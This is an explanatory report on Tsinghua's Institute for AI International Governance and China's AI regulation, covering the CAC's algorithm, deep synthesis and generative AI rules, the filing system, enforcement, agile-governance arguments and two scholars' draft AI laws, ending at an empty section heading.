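# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Regulation of AI in China

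## The institute and the three rules at the centre of its work

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its dean is Xue Lan, and Professor Liang Zheng is one of its two vice deans. Many of the announcements on I-AIIG's website concern diplomacy. In July 2026, for example, it co-hosted a side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

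The institute's scholars also study how China regulates AI at home, and they advise the government on it. China has no comprehensive AI law. Its regulators have relied on narrower rules, an approach close to what Xue calls agile governance. Three of these rules are central: the algorithm recommendation provisions (in force since 1 March 2022), the deep synthesis provisions (since 10 January 2023) and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (since 15 August 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on all three.

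### Where a departmental rule ranks

All three are departmental rules, which are binding rules issued by one or more ministries. China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks departmental rules below the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn rank below laws passed by the national legislature. A ministry adopts a rule at its own meeting and the minister signs it, so a rule can appear much faster than a law.

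Departmental rules have limited authority. They may only implement existing laws or existing State Council regulations, decisions and orders. Without such a basis, they may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights. When a matter falls under several ministries, the ministries must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly, which is why each of the three AI rules has several signatories. Departmental rules rank equally with one another, and the State Council settles conflicts between them.

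These limits shaped the drafting of the three rules. Each rule begins by listing the laws it is based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and for many breaches the penalty clauses refer the regulator to existing laws.

### The algorithm recommendation provisions

The CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the agency that regulates markets and competition issued these provisions together. The translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) uses "recommendation" broadly, to cover five kinds of technology: generating or synthesising content, pushing personalised content, ranking and selecting, filtering searches, and dispatching, such as assigning orders to couriers. Anyone who uses one of these to provide an online information service in mainland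 China has to comply, so the provisions apply to food-delivery platforms as well as video apps.

Some of the duties concern control of information. Providers must fill front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows with content that fits "mainstream value orientations", and they may not generate fake news or manipulate search rankings. Others protect users and workers. Providers may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and must safeguard the pay and rest of workers dispatched by an algorithm.

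Under the best-known duty, a provider must either offer users an option that does not target their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to turn recommendation off. If a user turns it off, the provider must stop the recommendations immediately. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags the system has attached to them.

A provider that omits the switch, or fails to file its algorithm when required, faces a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars), a negligible sum for a large platform. The provisions set no penalty for several breaches, including price discrimination, mistreatment of couriers and skipping a security assessment, so regulators must look for one in other laws and rules.

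### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It covers ordinary text generation as well as deepfakes. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) lists the CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry as the issuers.

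The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, AGORA's English text) place duties on service providers, the firms that supply them with technology, users and app stores. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must review both users' inputs and the system's outputs. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person affected and obtain that person's separate consent. Such tools also need a security assessment.

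Labelling works at two levels. Providers must add technical marks to everything their services produce or edit, without disturbing its use. Where the result might confuse or mislead the public, they must also add a conspicuous label. These cases include human-like dialogue, imitated voices, face swaps and realistic immersive scenes. Nobody may delete, alter or hide the labels.

Regulators punish breaches of the provisions under existing laws, with heavier penalties when the consequences are serious. The provisions contain no fine of their own. When regulators find a large security risk, they can also demand that a provider suspend new registrations or other services.

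### The Interim Measures and the retreat from the April draft

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 prompted a rule specifically for generative AI. Seven bodies issued it: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those that companies provide through an API.

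Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the training data's truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Their output must uphold "core socialist values" and may not include content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography, and harmful falsehoods. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by retraining the model or by similar means, and report to the authorities.

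The CAC had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023. The law firm Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) sets the two texts against each other, and the main changes are these:

| Matter | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Serving the public in mainland China; research and internal use expressly outside |
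| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain within three months | Stop it, remove it, retrain and report, with no deadline |
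| Penalty of its own | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, no fine |

The softening of the data duty matters most in practice, because no company training on text from the open web could guarantee that all of it was true. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the same law firm, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attribute the revision to public feedback and see it as a sign of more tolerance for an immature technology.

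Two of the changes are smaller than they look. The draft already referred to services to the public, so the July wording on research and internal use mainly clarified that these were exempt, which the word "developing" had left in doubt. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) confirms that the July version dropped both the fine and termination of service. But regulators must first apply the parent laws, including any fines they contain, and can fall back on warnings, criticism and suspension only where those laws contain no applicable provision.

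Duan and colleagues also count a reduced transparency duty among the concessions, because the July text drops the draft's article on information that affects users' trust. A comparison of the two texts supports this only in part. The draft required providers to supply that information when regulators asked for it, and a new article on inspections still requires them to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Similarly, the Interim Measures dropped the draft's real-name registration requirement, but the deep synthesis provisions kept theirs.

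### From the public-opinion test to a filing number

All three rules attach their heaviest procedural duties to services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation". None of them defines the phrase. It comes from a CAC rule of 2018, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). That rule names forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could incite people to a particular activity. A service that meets this public-opinion test goes through the following steps:

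1. The company carries out a security assessment or hires someone to do it. The assessment covers its content-review staff, identity checks, user logs, handling of unlawful information and arrangements for helping police and security agencies.
2. It sends the report to the local internet regulator and police before launch. They review it on paper, can order a repeat, and can inspect the company on site.
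3. Within ten working days of starting the service, it files the algorithm with the CAC online. It gives its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.
4. The CAC has 30 working days to answer. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are not, it refuses and gives the reason.
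5. The company displays the number in its app, reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

A new function, a marked rise in users, the spread of unlawful content or a written demand from the authorities can trigger another assessment.

On paper, filing comes after launch and depends only on whether the documents are complete. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compared the Chinese system with its British counterpart and found that, in practice, the Chinese one works as approval before market entry. It applies in effect to every AI service open to the public, and some app stores will not list an app without a filing number. A separate procedure has developed for large models, in which the company also submits lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions, and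 goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this procedure.

The register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 67 per cent were generative AI services and another 20 per cent were technical support for them. Three quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed the most, with 33.

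### One app under three rules

Suppose a company launches a public chatbot, adds a tool for swapping faces in videos, and puts a personalised news feed on the opening screen.

The Interim Measures apply to the chatbot. The company is responsible for the legality of its training data and for what the chatbot tells people, and it must have a channel for complaints. If the dialogue imitates a human closely enough to mislead people, the deep synthesis provisions also require a conspicuous label.

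The face-swapping tool is a typical example of what the deep synthesis provisions cover. The company must verify its users' identities, prompt them to get consent from the person whose face they use, assess the tool's security, and mark and label every clip. Since the tool generates video for the public, the Interim Measures very probably apply to it too.

The algorithm recommendation provisions apply to the company's news feed. The company must explain the basic principles of the feed and let users turn off its recommendations. It also needs a news licence before it can carry news.

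The feed and the chatbot would both meet the public-opinion test as regulators apply it. The company therefore submits a security assessment before launch and files its algorithms, using one self-assessment template for personalised recommendation and another for generative services. If the chatbot runs on the company's own large model, the company also goes through the model track.

The penalties do not closely match the harm. The rule that requires an off switch allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan for leaving it out, but the regulator has to rely on another law to penalise an unlabelled face swap, which could do much more damage.

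### Objections to the filing system

Chinese lawyers disagree about what filing is. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a critique by a master's student in law, sorts the literature into four camps. Some scholars treat filing as in effect a licence, because an unfiled product cannot enter the market. Some regard it as official confirmation of a provider's status, and others as mere notification. The fourth camp, which Liu joins, holds that filing is a "factual act" in which officials gather information without changing anyone's rights.

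The dispute matters in practice because, if filing works as a permit, ministries need a law or a State Council decision to require it, and departmental rules are not enough. Liu argues that officials check only the form of the documents and that a licence would be a barrier to new technology. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's own proposals, which include strict review and approval before a service starts, and harder still with the gatekeeping that Pi and colleagues describe. The evidence from practice seems to favour the view that filing is a licence, at least for large models.

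Liu's complaint about scope is easier to accept. Companies must look to the 2018 rule for the meaning of the public-opinion test, and that rule's closing clause could cover almost anything people use to communicate. Regulators can therefore include new products without amending a rule, but companies cannot tell from the text whether they are covered.

The public learns little from the register. Companies submit detailed technical material, but the published entry gives only basics such as the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product and the purpose. The CAC releases entries in batches as Word documents, and Pi and colleagues found no interface for searching or filtering them. Liu describes a lookup function on the filing website but agrees that the entries give little detail, because providers largely decide what to disclose. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether officials can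 verify all the detail they collect.

Users have also had trouble finding the off switch. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, written by a Chinese IT professional and translated by CSIS, describes a search for the switches when the provisions took effect in March 2022. The major apps had them, but several had hidden them, and even someone who knew what to look for needed a fair amount of time to find them. The article suggests requiring users' express permission before personalisation starts. This was one person's test in the first weeks, and apps may have improved since. The provisions leave room for the problem, though, because they require a "convenient" option without specifying where it must appear.

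### Later rules and enforcement

Regulators have kept adding rules of the same type. Labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They specify how providers covered by the three earlier rules must label AI-generated content, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley (2025). A rule on human-like interactive services, issued by the CAC and four other bodies, followed in July 2026. It covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and the elderly among the rule's duties. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rule's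 definitions and find it unclear which companies in the supply chain bear responsibility.

Much of the enforcement on record takes the form of campaigns. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the CAC met 19 platforms for food delivery, travel and similar services and told them to fix problems on a "negative list" of algorithm practices. By May, according to CAC figures in TechNode, 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments. Meituan, the delivery company, promised to change its overtime rules and how it allocates orders among riders. The travel site Qunar set up a task force to prevent repeat customers from being charged more. The 2022 provisions set no penalty of their own for breaching these duties, so the regulator seems to have used pressure to get what it could not easily get through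 fines. The figures do not measure whether riders now rest more or repeat customers pay less.

A second campaign, against the misuse of AI tools, had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content by September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Authorities also acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign mainly targeted false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent material and harm to minors.

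HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, a blog post on Chinese data law, summarises a batch of enforcement cases that the CAC published on 15 September. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program for AI chat and image generation without visible labels, the required hidden labels in the files' metadata, or a security assessment. The regulator ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu resold access to other firms' models through two websites, also without an assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the fault, so a reseller cannot assume that the model's maker has taken care of compliance. Regulators fined neither company, but in the same batch they fined two others for mishandling personal information, a field where China has a full law.

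## The institute's case for adaptive regulation

I-AIIG's scholars defend narrow rules like these. They argue that AI changes too fast for anyone to finish a complete set of rules in time, so an incomplete rule that officials can revise is more useful than a thorough one issued late.

### Why Xue accepts incomplete rules

Xue Lan explained agile governance in *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 interview with Kaiser Kuo for the Sinica podcast. He began with what scholars call the pacing problem, the gap between how fast a technology develops and how fast its rules do. He considers the gap unusually wide for AI because new frontier models now sometimes appear within weeks of each other, and because AI affects nearly every part of life, while biotechnology, for example, affects only certain sectors.

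A regulator normally reviews all the evidence, looks for gaps, drafts a comprehensive text and has experts and affected parties review it. Xue, a scholar of public policy, describes this as the regular way to govern. But AI has already changed by the time the regulator finishes, so he concludes that regulators must move fast and stop trying to be comprehensive or to get everything right.

He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies, and he prefers light-touch tools. He and Wang Jingyu recommend more self-regulation by industry and more spending on safety in *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* (2024).

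Xue still supports regulation. In a People's Daily interview, translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he said that society must have a say in where the companies building large models take it, and that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He praised China for introducing laws and regulations quickly when a problem emerges.

The argument for incomplete rules seems strongest where harms are frequent and each one is limited. In the same interview, Xue divides AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and says governments must prepare in advance because past experience is a poor guide. A quick rule after the first cases makes sense for fraud with cloned voices, since officials can see what went wrong and amend the rule. It makes much less sense for loss of control, where the first serious failure might be impossible to reverse.

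### Matching the tool to the risk

A regulator that acts quickly still has to choose which tool to use. In *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) begin by observing that most people who work on AI governance now accept agility as a goal but have little guidance on how to achieve it. They argue that hierarchical, bureaucratic agencies handle uncertainty badly. Reformers have often responded by sorting cases into classes.

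Xue and colleagues compare how AI businesses develop and how the technology advances in different fields, and review how other countries govern them. From this they derive dimensions for classifying risks and a matching set of policy tools. An official identifies an industry's features, finds the class it belongs to, and picks a combination of the tools for that class.

Two examples from a later speech by Xue help show why the industry matters. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he recalls reports from several years ago that AI could interpret medical images more accurately than doctors, although it remains difficult to decide who takes responsibility when lives are at stake. He also recalls California officials telling him that self-driving technology was ready for long-haul trucking, but that they expected slow adoption because truck drivers' unions opposed it. A liability rule might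 persuade a hospital to use the imaging system, but it would do little to speed the adoption of self-driving trucks, because the obstacle there is the loss of jobs.

By comparison, the public-opinion test is a crude way to classify services, since a service's influence on public opinion has little to do with whether it might injure a patient or take work away from a driver. A medical chatbot and a poetry generator can go through the same filing procedure.

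Xue's colleague Liang Zheng and two co-authors argued in 2024 that judging risk by the specific setting in which AI is used no longer works for large models, because one model performs many tasks in many settings. Yet in April 2026 Liang described China's approach as increasingly "scenario-based", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). The two positions are compatible if regulators classify applications by setting and treat the underlying models separately, which is roughly what the CAC does with its extra procedure for large models.

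### Why hard law needs soft law, and the reverse

*人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (Zeng, Liang and Zhang, 2024) contains the institute's most detailed argument about legal tools. It compares hard law, which the state can enforce, with soft law such as principles, standards, guidelines and industry codes.

They think hard law alone fails because legislatures are slow to pass it and find it difficult to amend. Officials also tend to impose it with little input from the companies and users who know the technology. And it has to specify in advance who owes which duty, which is hard when many firms contribute to one model and its uses keep changing. They cite the EU's AI Act, which was drafted with four levels of risk for AI systems before generative AI took off. They think generative AI's rise could defeat that scheme. ChatGPT reached 100 million active users in two months, so harm can spread widely before a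 legislature begins to act.

Soft law can fill gaps in the meantime. It can also let companies test and correct a rule, which the state can turn into law once it works. The paper calls soft law a "ferryman" for this reason.

They are nevertheless hard on the soft law that China has. They list four weaknesses: its makers follow no proper standards of drafting, it lacks authority, it binds companies only weakly, and nobody supervises how companies carry it out. Their evidence consists of examples:

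- Standards bodies often settle a text among industry contacts and invite public comment only afterwards, which leaves small companies with little influence.
- In July 2023 the Chinese car manufacturers' association and 16 carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge against "abnormal" pricing. The association then withdrew the clause because it conflicted with the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law.
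- A 2021 survey from Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes for AI worldwide, and 60 per cent of them published no enforcement mechanism.
- Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba all set up ethics committees, but the authors could find no ethics-review cases or transparency reports from any of them.

As remedies, the authors propose wider consultation when codes are drafted. Associations and companies would also file their codes with regulators, who would review them and strike out anything unlawful. To help put the codes into practice, suppliers would declare their compliance, auditors or other outside bodies would certify it, and laws would refer to existing technical standards. For supervision, companies would publish ethics cases and annual reports. Companies that break a code would suffer damage to their reputation, while those that follow it might receive lighter penalties from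 regulators.

These proposals would make soft law more credible, but some would also make it slower. Soft law was supposed to be faster than hard law, but a code that has to go through consultation, filing and official review begins to resemble hard law. The proposals do not specify how much delay would be acceptable.

They also warn state agencies not to bypass the normal legislative process by using soft law to impose hard regulation. This warning seems to apply to the CAC's procedure for large models, which lacks an explicit legal basis.

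### What the institute's scholars say about the three rules

Zeng, Liang and Zhang discuss the Interim Measures mainly for their effect on company practice. Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, three large Chinese platforms, responded to the measures by publishing their own rules for labelling AI-generated content and building labelling tools. Zeng, Liang and Zhang expected this practice to become an important source for national standards. The labelling measures of September 2025 fit that prediction, though they do not prove that officials borrowed from the platforms.

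Liang welcomed the Interim Measures when they took effect. He told Gong, in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023), that Chinese regulators were taking a more flexible approach to the unpredictable effects of generative AI. Their revision of the strict April draft gives his claim some support.

The 2024 paper is more critical of the algorithm recommendation provisions. They encourage industry bodies to set standards and discipline their members, but the authors describe this clause as idling because nobody has written the rules needed to carry it out. The paper does not assess the deep synthesis provisions. Xue mentions the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI in his 2026 speech, but only as examples of regulation aimed at specific risks.

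### Clear limits as a help to industry

In a CGTN interview that Tsinghua republished in March 2024, Liang also acknowledged companies' complaints that rules would slow down an industry already worried about its pace, but he argued that the industry's own development would be riskier without a "red line". If people cannot explain a form of intelligence or communicate with it, he said, compulsory limits are the only option, as they are for an animal in a zoo.

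Liang offered no data for the claim that rules help industry, but Xue's history of the car in the 2026 speech suggests a plausible way they could. Cars were at first luxuries for a few rich people. They became widespread with cheaper models, better roads, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws, and the rules made the roads safe enough for the market to grow. Xue thinks AI needs similar institutions, including liability rules, audits, certification and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

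The benefit that Liang describes depends on companies being able to tell what the rules require of them, as a driver can at a red light. A company that has to guess whether its app has "capacity for social mobilisation" gets much less of that benefit.

More recently, he has put more emphasis on building a system. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (2025), an article for China Daily, he described a flexible model in which government, scientists and industry manage risk together. In the April 2026 speech, he called the Chinese approach more institutionalised and systematic, and spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and preventing risk. In a draft paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, I-AIIG and Alibaba similarly expect China's framework for generative AI to keep changing as models and their uses develop.

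### The crackdown on technology companies

The most awkward episode for this account is the campaign against China's internet companies from late 2020 through 2021, which the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes in *Agility Over Stability* (2022). Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba, had to cancel the world's largest share offering 48 hours before trading was due to start. The competition regulator fined Alibaba and Meituan a total of 3.3 billion US dollars. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York.

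Regulators had moved fast, but few would call the result light or cooperative. Zhang traces the campaign to earlier delay. While China's leaders wanted growth, regulators avoided confronting the platforms, the companies lobbied for favourable treatment, and information about the harm was slow to reach the leaders. Once public discontent threatened social stability, the leaders intervened and the agencies all became aggressive at the same time.

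This is consistent with Xue's advice, but it weakens the claim that China's institutions are well suited to agile governance. Xue recommends early and narrow action, and the regulators had done the opposite. If they had dealt with the platforms' conduct step by step, they might not have needed a campaign. Zhang attributes both the delay and the overreaction to power concentrated at the top and weak judicial oversight, and she expects the swings to continue. Faster rule-making would not fix either cause.

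The government did correct itself, as a defender of the Chinese approach could point out, but it did so more than a year after the Ant decision. According to Competition Policy International (2022), the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which China's leaders set economic policy, called in December 2021 for fair regulation and for raising companies' confidence, as part of a turn towards more regular antitrust enforcement. Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* puts the loss in the companies' market value at over 1 trillion dollars, and a change of policy does not undo the damage to investors' trust.

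In 2022 Zhang thought the campaign had strengthened the bargaining position of merchants, drivers and couriers and restored some balance between innovation and regulation. By 2024 she saw few if any positive results. She thought the campaign had not encouraged new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the big companies.

Her research also identifies lobbying by the companies as one reason regulators acted so late, and treating companies as partners gives them more opportunities to lobby. I-AIIG's joint paper with Alibaba, a company subject to the rules, shows how close the two sides can get. Ling and Ma (2025), two legal scholars at Peking University, give some outside support to the description of China's regulation as a partnership. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, they find "partner-type" regulation in both China and Britain, and contrast it with a paternal model in the EU and a night-watchman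 model in the United States.

The partners are far from equal, though. Meituan paid a large antitrust fine in 2021, and in 2026 it promised the CAC to change how it treats its riders. The promise looks more cooperative, but the earlier fine had given Meituan good reason to comply.

### Whether companies know what is allowed

Rules can be both adjustable and clear. A precise rule that officials revise every year would give companies more certainty than a vague one that never changes. When the CAC revised the Interim Measures, companies could compare the two texts and see what had changed.

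In China, much of the uncertainty comes instead from how rules are worded and enforced, as with the undefined public-opinion test and the extra procedure for large models. Zhang makes the related point that the sudden policy shift during the crackdown itself created risk.

The institute's scholars reply, fairly, that detailed law can also become uncertain when the technology no longer fits the law's categories. That is a good reason to revise rules often but a weaker one for leaving the key terms undefined, and Liang's argument about red lines tends to support defining them.

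### Whether "soft law first" describes China

Zeng, Liang and Zhang write that China has no dedicated AI law and relies mainly on soft law to govern AI. Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 42 policy texts from January 2017 to April 2024, mostly from the websites of central party and government bodies, and sorted them by type:

| Type of text | Number | Share |
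|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 22 | 52% |
| Plans and opinions | 9 | 21% |
| Standards and guidelines | 6 | 14% |
| Principles and initiatives | 5 | 12% |

Liu and Yang conclude that hard regulation dominates and that soft constraints are too weak, but their count is biased. Of the 64 topic codes they assigned to the texts, 35 concerned data protection, where China has passed full laws, and only 15 concerned algorithms. They searched official websites, so they also missed most company codes and industry pledges, which make up much of what Zeng and colleagues mean by soft law. They counted only six standards and guidelines, whereas Zeng and colleagues mention more than 40 national standards for biometrics alone.

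About 60 per cent of the texts on algorithms were laws and regulations, so the result does not depend only on data protection.

A bigger problem with the 2024 paper's claim that China relied mainly on soft law is that it conflicts with the paper's own definition of hard law. The paper rejects the view that a clause without a penalty counts as soft law, and defines hard law as any document that a state body makes and backs with coercive force. China's three central AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, were already binding by that definition when the paper was written, and the paper leaves them out of its list of Chinese soft law.

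"Soft law first" describes the order in which China acted better than it describes the rules companies face now. The State Council published its AI development plan in 2017. Governance principles, including agile governance, followed in 2019, and ethical norms in 2021. The algorithm recommendation provisions took effect only in March 2022. For a company launching a chatbot today, binding rules come first, and standards and codes fill in the details.

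The two papers make similar recommendations. Zeng and colleagues want hard law to support soft law and call for faster AI legislation. Liu and Yang want strict law for high-risk uses such as biometric identification, and sandboxes combined with self-regulation for generative AI. They also acknowledge that overly rigid rules can discourage innovation, while soft law without legal force makes it hard for companies to form stable expectations.

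## One comprehensive AI law, or separate rules

China has no comprehensive AI law, but two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted one. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published the Model Law in August 2023. Legal academics from other institutions published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024.

Neither text has official status. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) explains that some scholars' drafts feed directly into official bills and others come to nothing. In 2005 a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua drafted a privacy law at the request of a government office, but the process stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and the law had changed so much that the draft was no longer usable. Little of it appears in the privacy law that took effect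 in 2021.

### The Model Law

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the CASS office for internet and information law, led the team behind the Model Law. The law's main tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services. In version 1.0, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a company needs a permit for anything on the list, while the provider of anything else only has to file.

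Officials would write the list and update it periodically. They would consider how much a kind of AI matters to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered or misused it. A developer would need the permit before starting research and development. Only a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could apply. It would have to show that it had qualified staff, security and ethics-review systems, and emergency plans. Officials would have 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and could extend the deadline by ten days. If a technical improvement or a new group of users later changed the risk, the company would have to apply again.

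Filing would work much as it does now, with the same deadlines, but the duty would no longer depend on the public-opinion test.

A National AI Office would run the system, writing rules, organising standards, monitoring risks and investigating violations. Developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many tasks, would also have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report.

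Under the draft, a serious violation could cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue, far more than the 100,000 yuan maximum in the algorithm recommendation provisions. A developer or provider that neglected its duties under the law would have to compensate the people its AI harmed, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. But officials would also publish a list of minor violations that carry no penalty, and companies with effective compliance systems could escape punishment.

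The draft's obvious gap is the list itself. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the translation, observed in DigiChina's forum that the draft is unclear about which capabilities count as high-risk, although the balance between safety and innovation depends on this. Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, objects to basing a law on lists of risks at all. In *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), Sun argues that danger arises when a system can do more than it understands and people then use it for a task that requires judgement. In Sun's view, a fixed list would tend to overregulate immature systems and miss problems in more autonomous ones. Sun would instead classify AI by its stage of development as well as its use, but this requires regulators to measure "understanding", and Sun admits that scholars have not agreed on where it begins.

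### How the Model Law changed

The CASS team released version 1.1 in September 2023 and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. By then the drafters came from one company and 20 academies and universities, and they included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

Version 2.0 was more favourable to industry. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) lists among its additions an expert committee on ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. Zhou Hui described further changes in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a symposium published in a Beijing university journal in May 2024. Providers outside the negative list would have to file only once they had a certain number of users. Anyone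 who releases free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or removed, and some cities would become special zones with more power to govern AI themselves.

Zhou Hui also described exempting pure research from filing as a way to lower costs. Version 1.0 already required only providers to file, so the user threshold is the larger concession. Research on the negative list still required a permit.

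### The Scholars' Draft

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law head the list of drafters. Zheng Zhifeng, another contributor to the symposium, calls the draft the joint work of seven universities. The draft has separate chapters on promoting AI and on individual rights, including the rights to equality, information, privacy and refusal. It also has specific rules for nine areas, including medical AI, self-driving cars, biometric identification and AI in courts.

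The strictest duties apply to "critical AI", which Zhang Linghan defines as covering:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of capability.

Developers and providers of critical AI must meet extra requirements for their internal organisation, assess and disclose risks, and prepare for emergencies. They do not need a permit. Wang and colleagues describe a notification system in which a company takes on the extra duties only after its AI is designated "critical". The two drafts also differ on liability. The Scholars' Draft presumes fault only for critical AI, so someone harmed by ordinary AI would have to prove the company was at fault.

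Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (English translation) would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. A company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model would be legally responsible for the product, although the model's provider would still owe a duty of care.

Zhang Linghan names two exemptions, for scientific research and for free, open-source AI. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law argues for four in the same symposium. Han says that without a research exemption, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments meant for commercial products. Han would exempt open-source developers because they cannot control what others do with their models. In Han's view, private and household use belongs under the Civil Code, because an AI law should deal mainly with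 unequal digital power, and military AI needs separate rules, because armed forces could hardly report to a civilian regulator.

The open-source exemption is the hardest provision to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A free foundation model can still be capable enough to count as critical. Han points out that its developer cannot control later use, but that is also a reason to check the model before release.

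### Where the institute's scholars stand

No evidence connects I-AIIG's scholars with either draft. The leaders of both groups work elsewhere, and none of the symposium's eight contributors is from Tsinghua. The Model Law group was large and could have included a Tsinghua scholar, but that possibility doesn't justify crediting the institute. In the symposium, Yang Jianjun cites a 2023 book by Liang Zheng, Xue Lan and others, but only on facial recognition.

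Xue's and Liang's statements don't settle whether they favour a single AI law. In June 2026 Xue told the Sinica podcast that regulators should stop trying to be comprehensive. That fits a system of separate rules, but he was describing how regulators should work, and he also praised China that year for introducing laws quickly when problems emerge. In a 2024 paper on soft law, Liang, Zeng and Zhang called for faster AI legislation, which could mean either one broad statute or several narrow ones. Xue's and Liang's general approach favours narrow rules for now, but neither should be counted as an opponent of an AI law.

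### The case for waiting

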